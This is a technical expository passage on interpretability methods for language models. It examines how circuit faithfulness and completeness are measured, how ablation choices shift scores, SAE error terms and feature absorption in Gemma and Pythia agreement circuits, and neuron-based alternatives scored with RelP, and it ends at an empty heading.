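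The relative-clause circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled are smaller than those in the table's first row. They have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of only 0.21. In the invented model from the first section, the gap between the full and the fully ablated model was 3.6, which multiplies the odds of the right verb by about 37. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 would recover 0.76 of the 3.6, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.

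In Pythia, 86 nodes recover a fifth of the model's performance, while about 100 recover most of it. Part of the reason is probably that the second result is an average over the four sentence structures, two of which need only simpler circuits. Only the low-scoring circuits have published labels. The unlabelled nodes may be weaker versions of the labelled ones, in which case the account of the two routes would still be roughly right, but they may also do something else.

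Together, the two scores suggest where the missing four fifths comes from. Raising the threshold only removes nodes, so the few nodes with the largest effects remain in the small circuits. If ablating those nodes is what removes the behaviour, the 86-node circuit has a completeness near 0, meaning that the rest of the model alone supplies almost none of the gap. Since the circuit alone supplies about 21 per cent, nearly 80 per cent would appear only when both are running, and the labelled nodes would depend heavily on nodes that the diagram leaves out.

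Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe these circuits less favourably in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They write that the method of Marks and colleagues can explain a model's behaviour only with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links. The two descriptions are compatible if Gao and colleagues mean explaining nearly all of the performance rather than half of it. In that case, a complete explanation would require interpreting a graph far too large to label by hand.

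### The missing first third

Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early nodes mostly process particular words, and the search and test sentences do not contain the same words. Suppose "secretaries" occurs only in the test sentences. A feature for that word would have no effect during the search, so it would not be in the circuit, and the test would set the feature to its mean. This would erase the subject's number before any later node could use it, so the circuit would fail the test even if its later part were correct.

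The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the first step of the proposed mechanism. In Pythia's relative-clause circuit, the group that detects the noun's number makes up well over half of the 86 nodes and extends from the embeddings to layer 4. If Marks and colleagues counted the excluded third in layers, the evaluation skips the embeddings and layers 0 and 1. Gemma's published circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase is much less affected. It has only one node before layer 13, so the exclusion removes at most one node.

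Marks and colleagues do not describe what the early layers do during the test. If these layers run normally, which seems likely, the rest of the circuit receives their full output, including that of nodes the search did not select. The scores would then measure how well the later two thirds of the circuit perform when the first third of the model is intact. Testing the early part of the circuit would require both sets of sentences to use the same nouns, in new combinations.

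### What an average can hide

The faithfulness formula first averages the output measure over all sentences and only then takes the ratio. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel. Consider an invented case with two inputs and a fully ablated model that scores 0 on both:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Circuit alone | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Faithfulness is (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1, the ideal score, even though the circuit doesn't match the model's preference on either input. On the first, its preference for the right verb is twice as strong as the model's, and on the second it has no preference. Faithfulness computed separately for each input would be 2 and 0.

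An agreement circuit could easily contain good features for plural subjects and poor ones for singular subjects. An exaggerated preference for "are" after plural subjects would then offset a missing preference for "is" after singular ones in the average score. Lower scores are just as ambiguous. A faithfulness of 0.21 could mean that the circuit is a weak version of the model's general mechanism, recovering about a fifth of the preference in every sentence, or that it is a strong mechanism for a special case, recovering all of the preference in about one sentence out of five and none in the others.

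Cancellation is harder with cross-entropy loss, which Gao and colleagues use to score their circuits. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token. If only two verbs are possible, a logit difference of *d* gives a loss of ln(1 + e^−*d*). The full model in the example has a loss of 0.02 on both inputs. The circuit has a loss of almost 0 on the first and 0.69 on the second, an average of 0.35. The circuit's surplus on the first input barely lowers the loss, because the full model was already nearly certain there, so the average still shows the failure on the second. Publishing the scores for individual sentences would be better still.

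### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Miller and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on the details of the test. Their main example is the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues in GPT-2 small, whose nodes are attention heads. Miller and colleagues varied whether the test ablates nodes or links, which value replaces the original, and whether a circuit may treat the same component differently at different positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0 or above 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen such scores, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different links.

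Wang and colleagues computed the mean over sentences with three different names, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they added more of these sentences. This is probably because an average over a few sentences retains their peculiarities, which disturb the nodes that remain active. A reported faithfulness score therefore partly reflects the size of the dataset used for the mean, which is not a property of the circuit.

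Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. In the agreement circuits, for example, the means that Marks and colleagues use preserve the template's grammar, so the circuit only has to add the subject's number. Gao and colleagues instead average over the model's whole training distribution, so a circuit also has to supply what is constant across the template's sentences, which makes a high score harder to get.

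Swapping values between paired inputs can also hide part of a mechanism. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to decide whether a Python variable is a set or a string. The variable name differs from pair to pair but is the same in both prompts of a pair. The model has to copy this name to find the variable's type, but a search by swapping misses the nodes that copy it because their values don't change. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with swaps, but the circuits were unsatisfying when they inspected them. Marks and colleagues searched with swaps and tested with means, so their test at least differed from their selection criterion.

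Another question is whether a circuit's faithfulness score is better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the informal criteria for a circuit into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier work, again with attention heads among the components. The sufficiency test compares a candidate with randomly drawn circuits. If the candidate contains what the task needs, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it includes the whole candidate. If only one random circuit in a hundred includes it but thirty in a hundred are just as faithful, then many parts of the model can perform the task and the candidate is not special.

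A partial necessity test makes a similar comparison for the damage caused by removing the circuit. A minimality test checks whether every link contributes, and an independence test checks, roughly, whether the model's output without the circuit is unrelated to its original output. Well-known circuits do not pass all of these tests. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the minimality and independence tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test.

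Marks and colleagues kept some of this in their later work on features. They use position-specific means, as Wang and colleagues did, and measure both faithfulness and completeness, which are informal tests of sufficiency and necessity. They also plot scores against circuit size to avoid relying on a single threshold. Li and Subramani later examined how far zero and mean ablation agree across tasks. The agreement study uses a circuit of neurons as its baseline and omits the comparison with random circuits. Most SAE features are zero on any given sentence, so 100 random ones would do almost nothing and any candidate would beat them. A fair test would draw only from features that are active on the agreement sentences.

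### Testing the links

Node ablation does not test the links in an agreement diagram, and with 86 nodes there are up to 86 × 85 / 2 = 3,655 pairs that a link could connect. None of the experiments in Marks and colleagues' appendices cuts a link and measures what happens.

A test of the links would ablate the connections that the diagram omits. The model would compute each node in the circuit from the actual values of the nodes that link to it and the mean values of all others. If the "plural verb" feature still activated after plural subjects, the diagram would contain the inputs that matter. This test is stricter than the node test because it stops nodes in the circuit from influencing each other through connections missing from the diagram.

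*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how reliable estimated links are. It compares three ways of finding links on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known because researchers built them in. The first is a one-step gradient estimate, closely related to the one Marks and colleagues use for links. The second uses integrated gradients. The third is the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, which needs no gradients of the model. The table gives averages over 16 transformers.

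| Method | True links that it found | Reported links that were true |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 30% | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | 49% | 85% |
| CircuitLasso | 40% | 71% |

All three methods missed more than half of the true links, and the one-step estimate did worst. The percentages are rough, since the circuits have only two to eight links and a single miss can halve the score. The links also connect whole components rather than SAE features. Still, these circuits are much simpler than an 86-node circuit in a pretrained model, so the result gives little reason to trust unverified links in the larger circuit.

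CircuitLasso learns links from correlations. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They ran the model on 8,551 training sentences and used published SAEs with 32,768 features for the output of each of the 12 layers. For every sentence, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens. They then predicted the features of each layer from those of the layer before by choosing coefficients *A* that minimise

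prediction error + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of *A*)

The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and each remaining one becomes a link from an earlier layer to a later one. A final set of coefficients predicts the linguists' judgement from the features of layer 12.

Some of the features have plausible labels. One in layer 12 is active on words that end in "-self", as in "He said that himself was hungry", and its activation falls to zero if "him" replaces "himself". But Yin and colleagues call some of the links between features spurious. For example, a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 is linked to the "-self" feature in layer 12, which they attribute to sentences that contain both kinds of word. In the example sentence, the link cannot be causal because "hungry" comes after "himself", and attention in GPT-2 passes information only from earlier to later positions. The method cannot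 detect this because averaging over the tokens discards their order.

Yin and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating first features and then links. Ablating features in GPT-2 itself gave faithfulness and completeness scores comparable to those of a circuit found with the method of Marks and colleagues. To make the comparison fair, they had removed the error nodes and the attention and MLP features from the comparison circuit. Ablating links, which Marks and colleagues had not done, showed that a small set of links governs the prediction.

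The link test, however, is run on a linear model, a simplified substitute for GPT-2. Yin and colleagues set one of its coefficients to zero and observe how its prediction changes. Suppose the regression has assigned a large coefficient to the link between two features that merely occur together. Deleting that coefficient changes the prediction, because the prediction is a sum that includes this term, so the link looks essential even though GPT-2 may have no such connection. The test can thus show which links affect the regression's prediction, but a spurious link can pass it as easily as a real one. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

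The scores were also computed on the same sentences used to fit the coefficients, which is a further weakness. At the chosen penalty, the final classifier was right on 95.7 per cent of the training sentences but only 72.8 per cent of new ones. The sparsest version, whose coefficients had almost vanished, was still right on 69.1 per cent of new sentences, so most of what the chosen classifier had learned beyond that version did not generalise. The circuit may therefore be a better explanation of how the classifier fits its 8,551 training sentences than of how GPT-2 represents grammar.

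### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter than any of these tests because it also tests the labels. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two conditions. If two values of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them must not harm performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any other value it takes on ordinary text must not harm performance either.

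Suppose the hypothesis is that a feature in the agreement circuit means only "plural subject", and its activation is 5 on "The parents" and 8 on "The secretaries near the cars". The first condition is that these values are interchangeable, so setting the feature to 8 on "The parents" should not change the model's preference for "are". If the preference changes, the size of the activation carries information that the label omits. For the second condition, one replaces every node outside the circuit with its value on unrelated text, such as a recipe or a line of code, and repeatedly draws new values. The first condition would fail if someone shuffled the labels, unlike faithfulness and completeness.

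Gao and colleagues tried to meet this standard with models designed to be easy to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections. The links in their circuits are nonzero weights, so nobody has to estimate whether a link exists. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token, with all other nodes fixed at their means. The circuit that decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 links.

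Even these circuits do not fully meet the first condition. To test it, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a switch that has only two values, low and high. If a node only indicates whether something is present, the switch should work as well as the original. It did for some tasks but not for others. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, for example, one node has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes grow steadily over the course of the text. These nodes can still have a clear meaning, but an explanation would have to cover how large their values are as well as when they are active.

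The second condition is harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Mean ablation sets the supposedly irrelevant nodes to one typical value, while causal scrubbing requires the circuit to work with every ordinary value of those nodes. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second condition much harder to satisfy even without the first. They settled for the mean and give several reasons why this loses little. One is that an unnatural average matters only if the circuit depends on those nodes, and then it should harm performance far more often than improve it. They also ablated each circuit in the otherwise intact model, and performance collapsed.

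Gao and colleagues argue, plausibly, that unnatural values rarely help, but they do not measure this. One known exception is the pair of heads in GPT-2 small whose removal raises the score. They conclude that full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing. The first condition would probably be no easier to meet with SAE features in a pretrained model, because their activations also vary widely in strength. Marks and colleagues did not apply the test to the agreement circuits.

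Gao and colleagues also tested their account of the bracket circuit by using it to predict a mistake. According to that account, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal until the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unablated model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, as the account also implies.

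Similarly, if number trackers in Gemma carry the subject's number to the verb, the model should produce more wrong verb forms in sentences where the trackers fade before the end of the noun phrase. One could find such sentences from the trackers' activations alone, then check the verbs the intact model produces, without having to choose a replacement value for the activations.

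## What the features miss: error terms and a spelling task

A circuit's features can miss part of a computation because the SAE failed to reconstruct it, leaving it in an error node. This happens with subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. In other cases, the SAE may have captured the missing part in a feature that the search did not select. This seems to happen when the same model names the first letter of a word.

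### Agreement without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues report their headline faithfulness scores for circuits that include error nodes. When they removed the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs, performance fell somewhat. Also removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness circuits could reach.

This difference makes sense because each attention layer or MLP adds only one term to the residual stream, so removing its error node leaves the other terms intact. Removing a residual stream error node erases everything that SAE failed to reconstruct, whichever component wrote it, and in Gemma this happens after each of the 26 layers.

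When a circuit includes error nodes, its faithfulness measures whether the chosen nodes are enough to produce the behaviour, not whether anyone can interpret them. If the SAEs were so bad that no feature was ever active, each error node would contain the whole activation, apart from a constant, and a circuit of all the error nodes would have a faithfulness of 1 without explaining anything. For a six-token sentence in Gemma, that circuit would have 3 × 26 × 6 = 468 nodes, slightly fewer than the 500 or so that recover most of the performance with the real SAEs. A small node count therefore doesn't show that a faithful circuit is interpretable, and one also needs the scores without error nodes.

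Those scores also have a weakness, because setting every error to its mean may put the model in a state it would never otherwise be in. But the search selects nodes by the estimated effect of swapping their values between paired sentences, so the error nodes in the agreement circuit must carry some information about the subject's number. The completeness test showed that the errors are not enough without the features, so the errors and features look more like inputs to an AND gate, or steps of one route, than like alternative routes.

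### Restoring features in Gemma-2-2B

Another group of researchers examined this in Gemma-2-2B, using the relative-clause sentences and the Gemma Scope SAEs. They focused on the residual-stream error nodes and called their results preliminary. To save computation, they used attribution patching, after checking that its estimates for these nodes correlate almost perfectly with the exact effects.

They started from a pattern in the published circuit. In "The girls that the assistants hate", the error nodes at "hate" form a chain, each mainly influencing the error node of a later layer. Attention brings the subject's number to "hate" at about layer 16. The error node with the largest effect is in layer 17 and has a strong link to a "plural subject" feature in layer 18. After layer 18, the error nodes' effects drop sharply, and the nodes stop influencing features.

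The group hypothesised that the errors contain unfinished versions of features such as "plural subject". This builds on cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic researchers that a model may compute a feature in pieces over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might detect the feature only after the last piece has been added to the residual stream, and until then the pieces would count as error.

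Before testing this, the group found a problem with scoring sentences individually. The faithfulness formula divides by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one, which is close to zero when the model has no clear preference between the verbs. If the gap is 0.1 and the circuit scores 0.5 above the ablated model, faithfulness is 5. They kept only sentences where the model's preference for the right verb exceeded 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

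The drop does not carry over directly to the scores of Marks and colleagues, because they average before dividing, which gives undecided sentences little influence. The result after filtering is more worrying, because the circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. The middling average therefore described hardly any individual sentence.

In the main experiment, the group set the residual error nodes at the last word to their means in every layer except the last two (layers 0 to 23). This reduced faithfulness to 0.13. In each layer, they then restored the features with the largest estimated effects to their values in an unablated run.

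| Features restored at the last word | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | Hardly any change |
| 25 features in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9 |
| 3 features in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The simplest version of the hypothesis, that the errors matter only because they lead to the one "plural subject" feature, is therefore false. A version in which they lead to a few dozen features in layers 18 and 19 could still be true. Restoring layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect, so the recovery depends on the later layers.

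But the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. In an unablated run, the late features already reflect the subject's number, so restoring them gives the model the answer and could repair the output after almost any earlier damage. The group recognised part of this problem. They noted that a failure to recover would have refuted the hypothesis, but a recovery leaves open the possibility that the errors also act through a route that bypasses the restored features. A useful control would be to cause similar damage by ablating earlier features instead of errors, then restore the same late features. If performance recovered just as well, the experiment would show only that agreement passes through layers 18 to 21.

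A second experiment located the damage more precisely by ablating the errors of four neighbouring layers at a time. This did the most harm in layers 14 to 17 and very little from layer 18 on. Ablating the errors of layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. These results fit the idea that the errors matter until the late features have formed, although other parts of the model may compensate for an ablation and hide its effect.

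No set of restored features made up for the loss of the error node in the last layer. Restoration worked better when the researchers set the errors to zero instead of their means, and it reached a faithfulness of 1 with 100 features per layer from layers 16 to 19. They had expected the opposite, because zero should be a less natural value than the mean.

A simpler possibility is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs have not learned. The group found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something as common as grammatical number, but they could not rule this out. Ablating the errors may also disrupt later layers just by giving them unfamiliar inputs, though this cannot be the whole explanation, because the selected errors carry information about number.

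To test the hypothesis without ablation, the group tried to train a crosscoder, a sparse network that reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. A single crosscoder feature can span layers, so it might capture what single-layer SAEs miss. However, many of the features became permanently inactive, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations poorly, and the group stopped there. They proposed that others find crosscoder features that match the important SAE features in layers 18 and 19, check whether their strength in earlier layers follows the effects of the error nodes, and restore only the features whose strength does.

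### What SAE errors consist of

Research on SAE errors in general helps to narrow down the explanations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation as well as possible, which divides the error into two parts:

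*ε*(*x*) = *Bx* + remainder

Engels and colleagues call *Bx* the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Depending on the SAE, *Bx* accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error on activations held out from the fit. If the errors were random noise, the figure would be about zero. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces (whole groups of directions in the activation).

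Among SAEs with the same number of active features per token, the linear error shrinks as the SAE gets wider (has more features in total). The nonlinear error stays about the same in the middle layers tested, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and shrinks a little in some other layers. This suggests that features the SAE has not yet learned are mainly in the linear part, and that the nonlinear part is something else.

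To test this reading, Engels and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear error, and its features scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both errors affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless.

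They also tried to predict the error in layer 20 from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. These reconstructions accounted for at most about 10 per cent of the total error, so most of it cannot be a simple linear consequence of features in earlier SAEs. This result is consistent with the idea of unfinished features but does not specifically support it.

A 2024 result by Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues discuss, had suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with moving the activations equally far in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did. The difference remained after Gurnee corrected the length of the reconstructions, so it was not caused by the SAEs' tendency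 to make activations too small.

A random direction may be an unfair comparison, though, because many directions that ordinary text never uses may have little effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a better baseline, moving the activation along the difference between two real activations. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors no longer had an abnormally large effect. So the errors lie in directions that affect the model's output, but they seem to disrupt it no more than realistic changes of the same size.

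The Gemma agreement study did not separate the linear error from the nonlinear error. One could ablate the whole error as before and then restore only the linear part, *Bx*, or only the nonlinear remainder. If restoring *Bx* recovered the correct verb, the missing information would probably be in features or subspaces that a different SAE could learn. If only restoring the remainder did, a wider SAE of the same kind would be less likely to help.

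### How specific features absorb general ones

Even when an SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly, its features can be inactive on inputs that fit their labels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It arises when one property implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it must start with S.

Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, *s* for "starts with S" and *w* for the word itself. An SAE with a feature for each would have two active features on this word, each with an activation of 1. Alternatively, it could learn a single feature along *s* + *w* and keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Because feature directions have length one, the combined feature needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the model's activation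 exactly, but the second reduces the sum of feature activations from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from 2 to 1. It therefore has a lower training loss whether the penalty is on the sum or the number.

The "starts with S" feature still works on most other words that start with S, so its most active examples look convincing. But it now represents "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other words that have their own feature". The label of the "short" feature is also incomplete, because that feature represents both the word and its first letter.

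Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE's version of the first stopped activating whenever the second was present, and its version of the second pointed along the sum of both. The other two features were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of setting.

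Chanin and colleagues' main example from a real model is in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE feature detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S words that are detected, and 1 is perfect.) On "short", this S feature is inactive, while a feature for the word "short" is active. To test whether the "short" feature carried the spelling information instead, they trained a linear classifier to recognise an initial S from the model's activations. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the S feature is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

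Ablating the word feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the classifier's direction was removed from the feature beforehand, ablating what remained had no significant effect. This is good causal evidence that the model was getting the letter from the absorbed component, not from something else about the word.

Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. They looked for words on which the classifier recognised the first letter but all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which several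 features together represent the letter or the main feature is only weakened. They also stopped at layer 17 because by then attention has moved the letter information to another position, so ablating the word's own features has little effect.

Number agreement has the same structure. "Women" is always plural, so a feature for "women" could absorb the plural direction and leave a general "plural noun" feature inactive. The Pythia circuit does contain such word-specific features at the subject. If they have absorbed the subject's number, a circuit found with one set of nouns would lack the features it needs for other nouns. That could partly explain why the early nodes are hard to evaluate on new sentences, and why a circuit can work on some sentences and fail on others. No one has measured absorption in the agreement circuits, so this is only a possibility.

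### The "starts with E" circuit

The researchers ran a small follow-up experiment to examine what absorption might mean for a circuit. The task was to name the first letter of a word after two worked examples, and the answer was always E. The output measure was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They estimated the effect of each feature in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features and 5,000 prompts.

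Two features had average effects about ten times as large as any other feature's. A search for a very small circuit would presumably keep these two and ablate the rest. The researchers therefore called a prompt a failure if some other feature had the largest effect on it. About 20 per cent of the prompts were failures, including one with the token "Env".

If absorption explained the failures, with a feature for "Env" having taken over the letter, the missing feature should point partly in the same direction as the main ones. But it had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6 per cent of the failures, less often than a random direction would. Among all the SAE's features, nearly a quarter exceeded that threshold, which is roughly what chance predicts. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in such a space exceeds 0.025 with at least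 one of two others about 22 per cent of the time.

The researchers suggest that the missing features may be backups that promote "E" when the main features do not. They did not test this, and absorption remains possible. Chanin and colleagues compared features with a classifier's direction, whereas this experiment compared them with the two main features, which may not point in quite the same direction. Absorption also requires the main features to be inactive, but this experiment's definition of a failure does not.

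The 20 per cent figure shows that the features with the largest average effect are often not the ones that matter most for a particular input. A failure in this sense does not mean that the circuit would give the wrong answer. The researchers did not ablate the other features to see whether the model still chose "E", so the two main features might be enough even on "Env". The experiment also relied on a gradient estimate at one layer and for one letter.

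This applies to any search that ranks nodes by their average effect, including the one for the agreement circuits. A feature with an effect of 2 on one input in a hundred and none on the others has an average effect of 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia, even though the feature may determine the answer on that one input. If many words each depend on their own feature, the search can miss all of these features and still produce a circuit with a fairly good average score.

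### What a better SAE could mend

Earlier SAEs systematically reconstructed activations as too small because the training penalty pushed every feature's activation down. Newer designs largely correct this by penalising or limiting the number of active features instead, although Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are still about 10 per cent shorter than the activations they replace.

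Wider SAEs should miss fewer features, but they also have room for more word-specific features, and absorption increases. Making an SAE less sparse reduces both nonlinear error and absorption, but then more features are active on every token, and the first-letter features respond to many words that start with other letters. Because of these trade-offs, Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting size and sparsity can solve the problem. Large SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

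Engels and colleagues also tried a better way of choosing the active features while keeping the SAE's directions fixed. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Training an SAE to preserve the model's output instead of its activations does not obviously help either. Lee and Heimersheim found that the features of such SAEs affect the output no more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs.

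Absorption may be easier to reduce by changing the training objective, because its cause is known. Chanin and colleagues suggest penalties that take hierarchies into account, so that a general feature can stay active alongside a specific one without increasing the penalty. More recent designs follow this approach. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, organises features in a hierarchy and includes the first-letter test for absorption in its evaluation. A lower absorption rate on that test would be encouraging, but it would not show that a feature for the end of a plural noun phrase is active wherever it should be, because spelling is an unusually clean case, with 26 known categories and a right answer for every word.

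Explaining the error nodes in Gemma's agreement circuit may require a different kind of network. If the missing information is spread over several layers, a single-layer SAE isn't trained to combine the pieces into one feature, however wide it is. A crosscoder could in principle find such a feature, but the only attempt to train one on this circuit failed. The researchers who tried it also judged that recent improvements to SAEs had made features more interpretable but had not helped explain the errors.

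The failures in the "starts with E" task might persist even with a perfect SAE. If the model uses different features for different words, an accurate SAE will represent them separately, and selecting features by average effect will still leave most of them out. Researchers could instead keep the most important features for each input, but the circuit would then grow with the vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues expect a similar problem from absorption, and warn that describing a behaviour may take many more features than a small circuit contains.

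## The agreement task with neurons in place of features

The best argument for building agreement circuits from SAE features was that circuits built from neurons were much larger. In Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues needed about 50,000 neurons to recover half of the performance, while about 500 features and error nodes recovered most of it. Arora and colleagues reran the agreement benchmark with a different choice of neurons and a different way of ranking them, and the difference in size almost disappeared.

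Arora and colleagues mainly used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence structures, they searched for a circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a published collection, and have eight times as many features as the activation has coordinates. They kept the nodes with the highest estimated effects, set all others to their means, and repeated this for many circuit sizes. As in the original study, an error node could join a feature circuit if its estimated effect was large enough, but here each circuit contains only one kind of node, such as neurons in the MLP outputs or features of the residual stream.

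### Neurons inside the MLP

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 inner neurons, which it projects down to 4,096 output coordinates. The original baseline used the output coordinates, while Arora and colleagues used the inner neurons. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, with integrated gradients as the ranking method in both cases.

To see how the difference can be so large, suppose one inner neuron encodes that the subject is plural. The projection multiplies the neuron's value by a fixed list of 4,096 weights and adds the result to the output, which spreads the information over thousands of output coordinates. A circuit of inner neurons can preserve the information with one node, but a circuit of output neurons needs a great many, each with a small effect.

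Arora and colleagues suggest that inner neurons work better because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. The output coordinates have no such special status, since one could rotate the residual stream's coordinate system, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same behaviour but completely different output neurons.

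The estimated effects fit this explanation. They vary more among inner neurons than among output neurons, with more extreme values, so a few inner neurons account for more of the total. The highest-scoring inner neurons are also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring output neurons are concentrated in the last two.

A 100-fold reduction would be about enough to close the original gap in Gemma-2-2B, since 50,000 / 100 = 500. This calculation is rough because the original baseline also included neurons from attention outputs and the residual stream, but Arora and colleagues did find a reduction of about that size in Gemma-2-2B too.

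### How RelP scores a node

With integrated gradients, circuits of inner neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025). The latter group's paper, *RelP*, bases the method on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

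Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies a gradient by the change in a node's value:

score = (gradient of *m* in the linearised model) × (*a*_clean − *a*_patch)

Here *m* is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, so a positive score means that the node supports the right verb. To get the gradient, RelP runs the model normally on the clean input and stores certain intermediate numbers. It then does one backward pass with modified rules:

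| Operation | What it computes | What changes in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the vector divided by its overall size | the size counts as a constant |
| Attention | a weighted sum over positions | the weights count as constants |
| Activation function | *x* × *σ*(*x*), where *σ*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 | *σ*(*x*) counts as a constant |
| Gated MLP | the product of two numbers that depend on the same input | RelP halves the gradient |

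Normalisation can make an ordinary gradient misleading. A vector with a single coordinate, *x* = 5, becomes 1 when divided by its own size, and it would also become 1 if *x* were 6. The gradient is therefore zero, as if *x* contributed nothing. If the size is instead treated as a constant 5, the gradient is 1/5, and multiplying it by *x* gives 1, the whole output.

The halving is for models such as Llama, in which each inner neuron's value is a product of two factors. Suppose these factors are 2*x* and 3*x* with the activation function's gate held constant. At *x* = 1 their product is 6, but the gradient of 6*x*² is 12, so gradient times input gives *x* credit for twice the output. Halving gives the correct 6. Without it, the credit would double at every MLP along a route, so a route through five MLPs would get 32 times the correct credit.

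With these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer as RelP moves back through the model. Arora and colleagues call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score. Conserving the total doesn't guarantee that each node's share equals its indirect effect.

Because the attention weights are constant in the linearised model, a node gets no credit for changing which words the model attends to, and would score zero if it did nothing else. This could matter for agreement, since the boundary features in Pythia's circuit are supposed to help attention carry the subject's number to the verb. However, Arora and colleagues use the linearised model only to rank the nodes. They ablate the nodes in the original model, so if RelP had missed important ones, the circuit should score badly.

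### How accurate the ranking is

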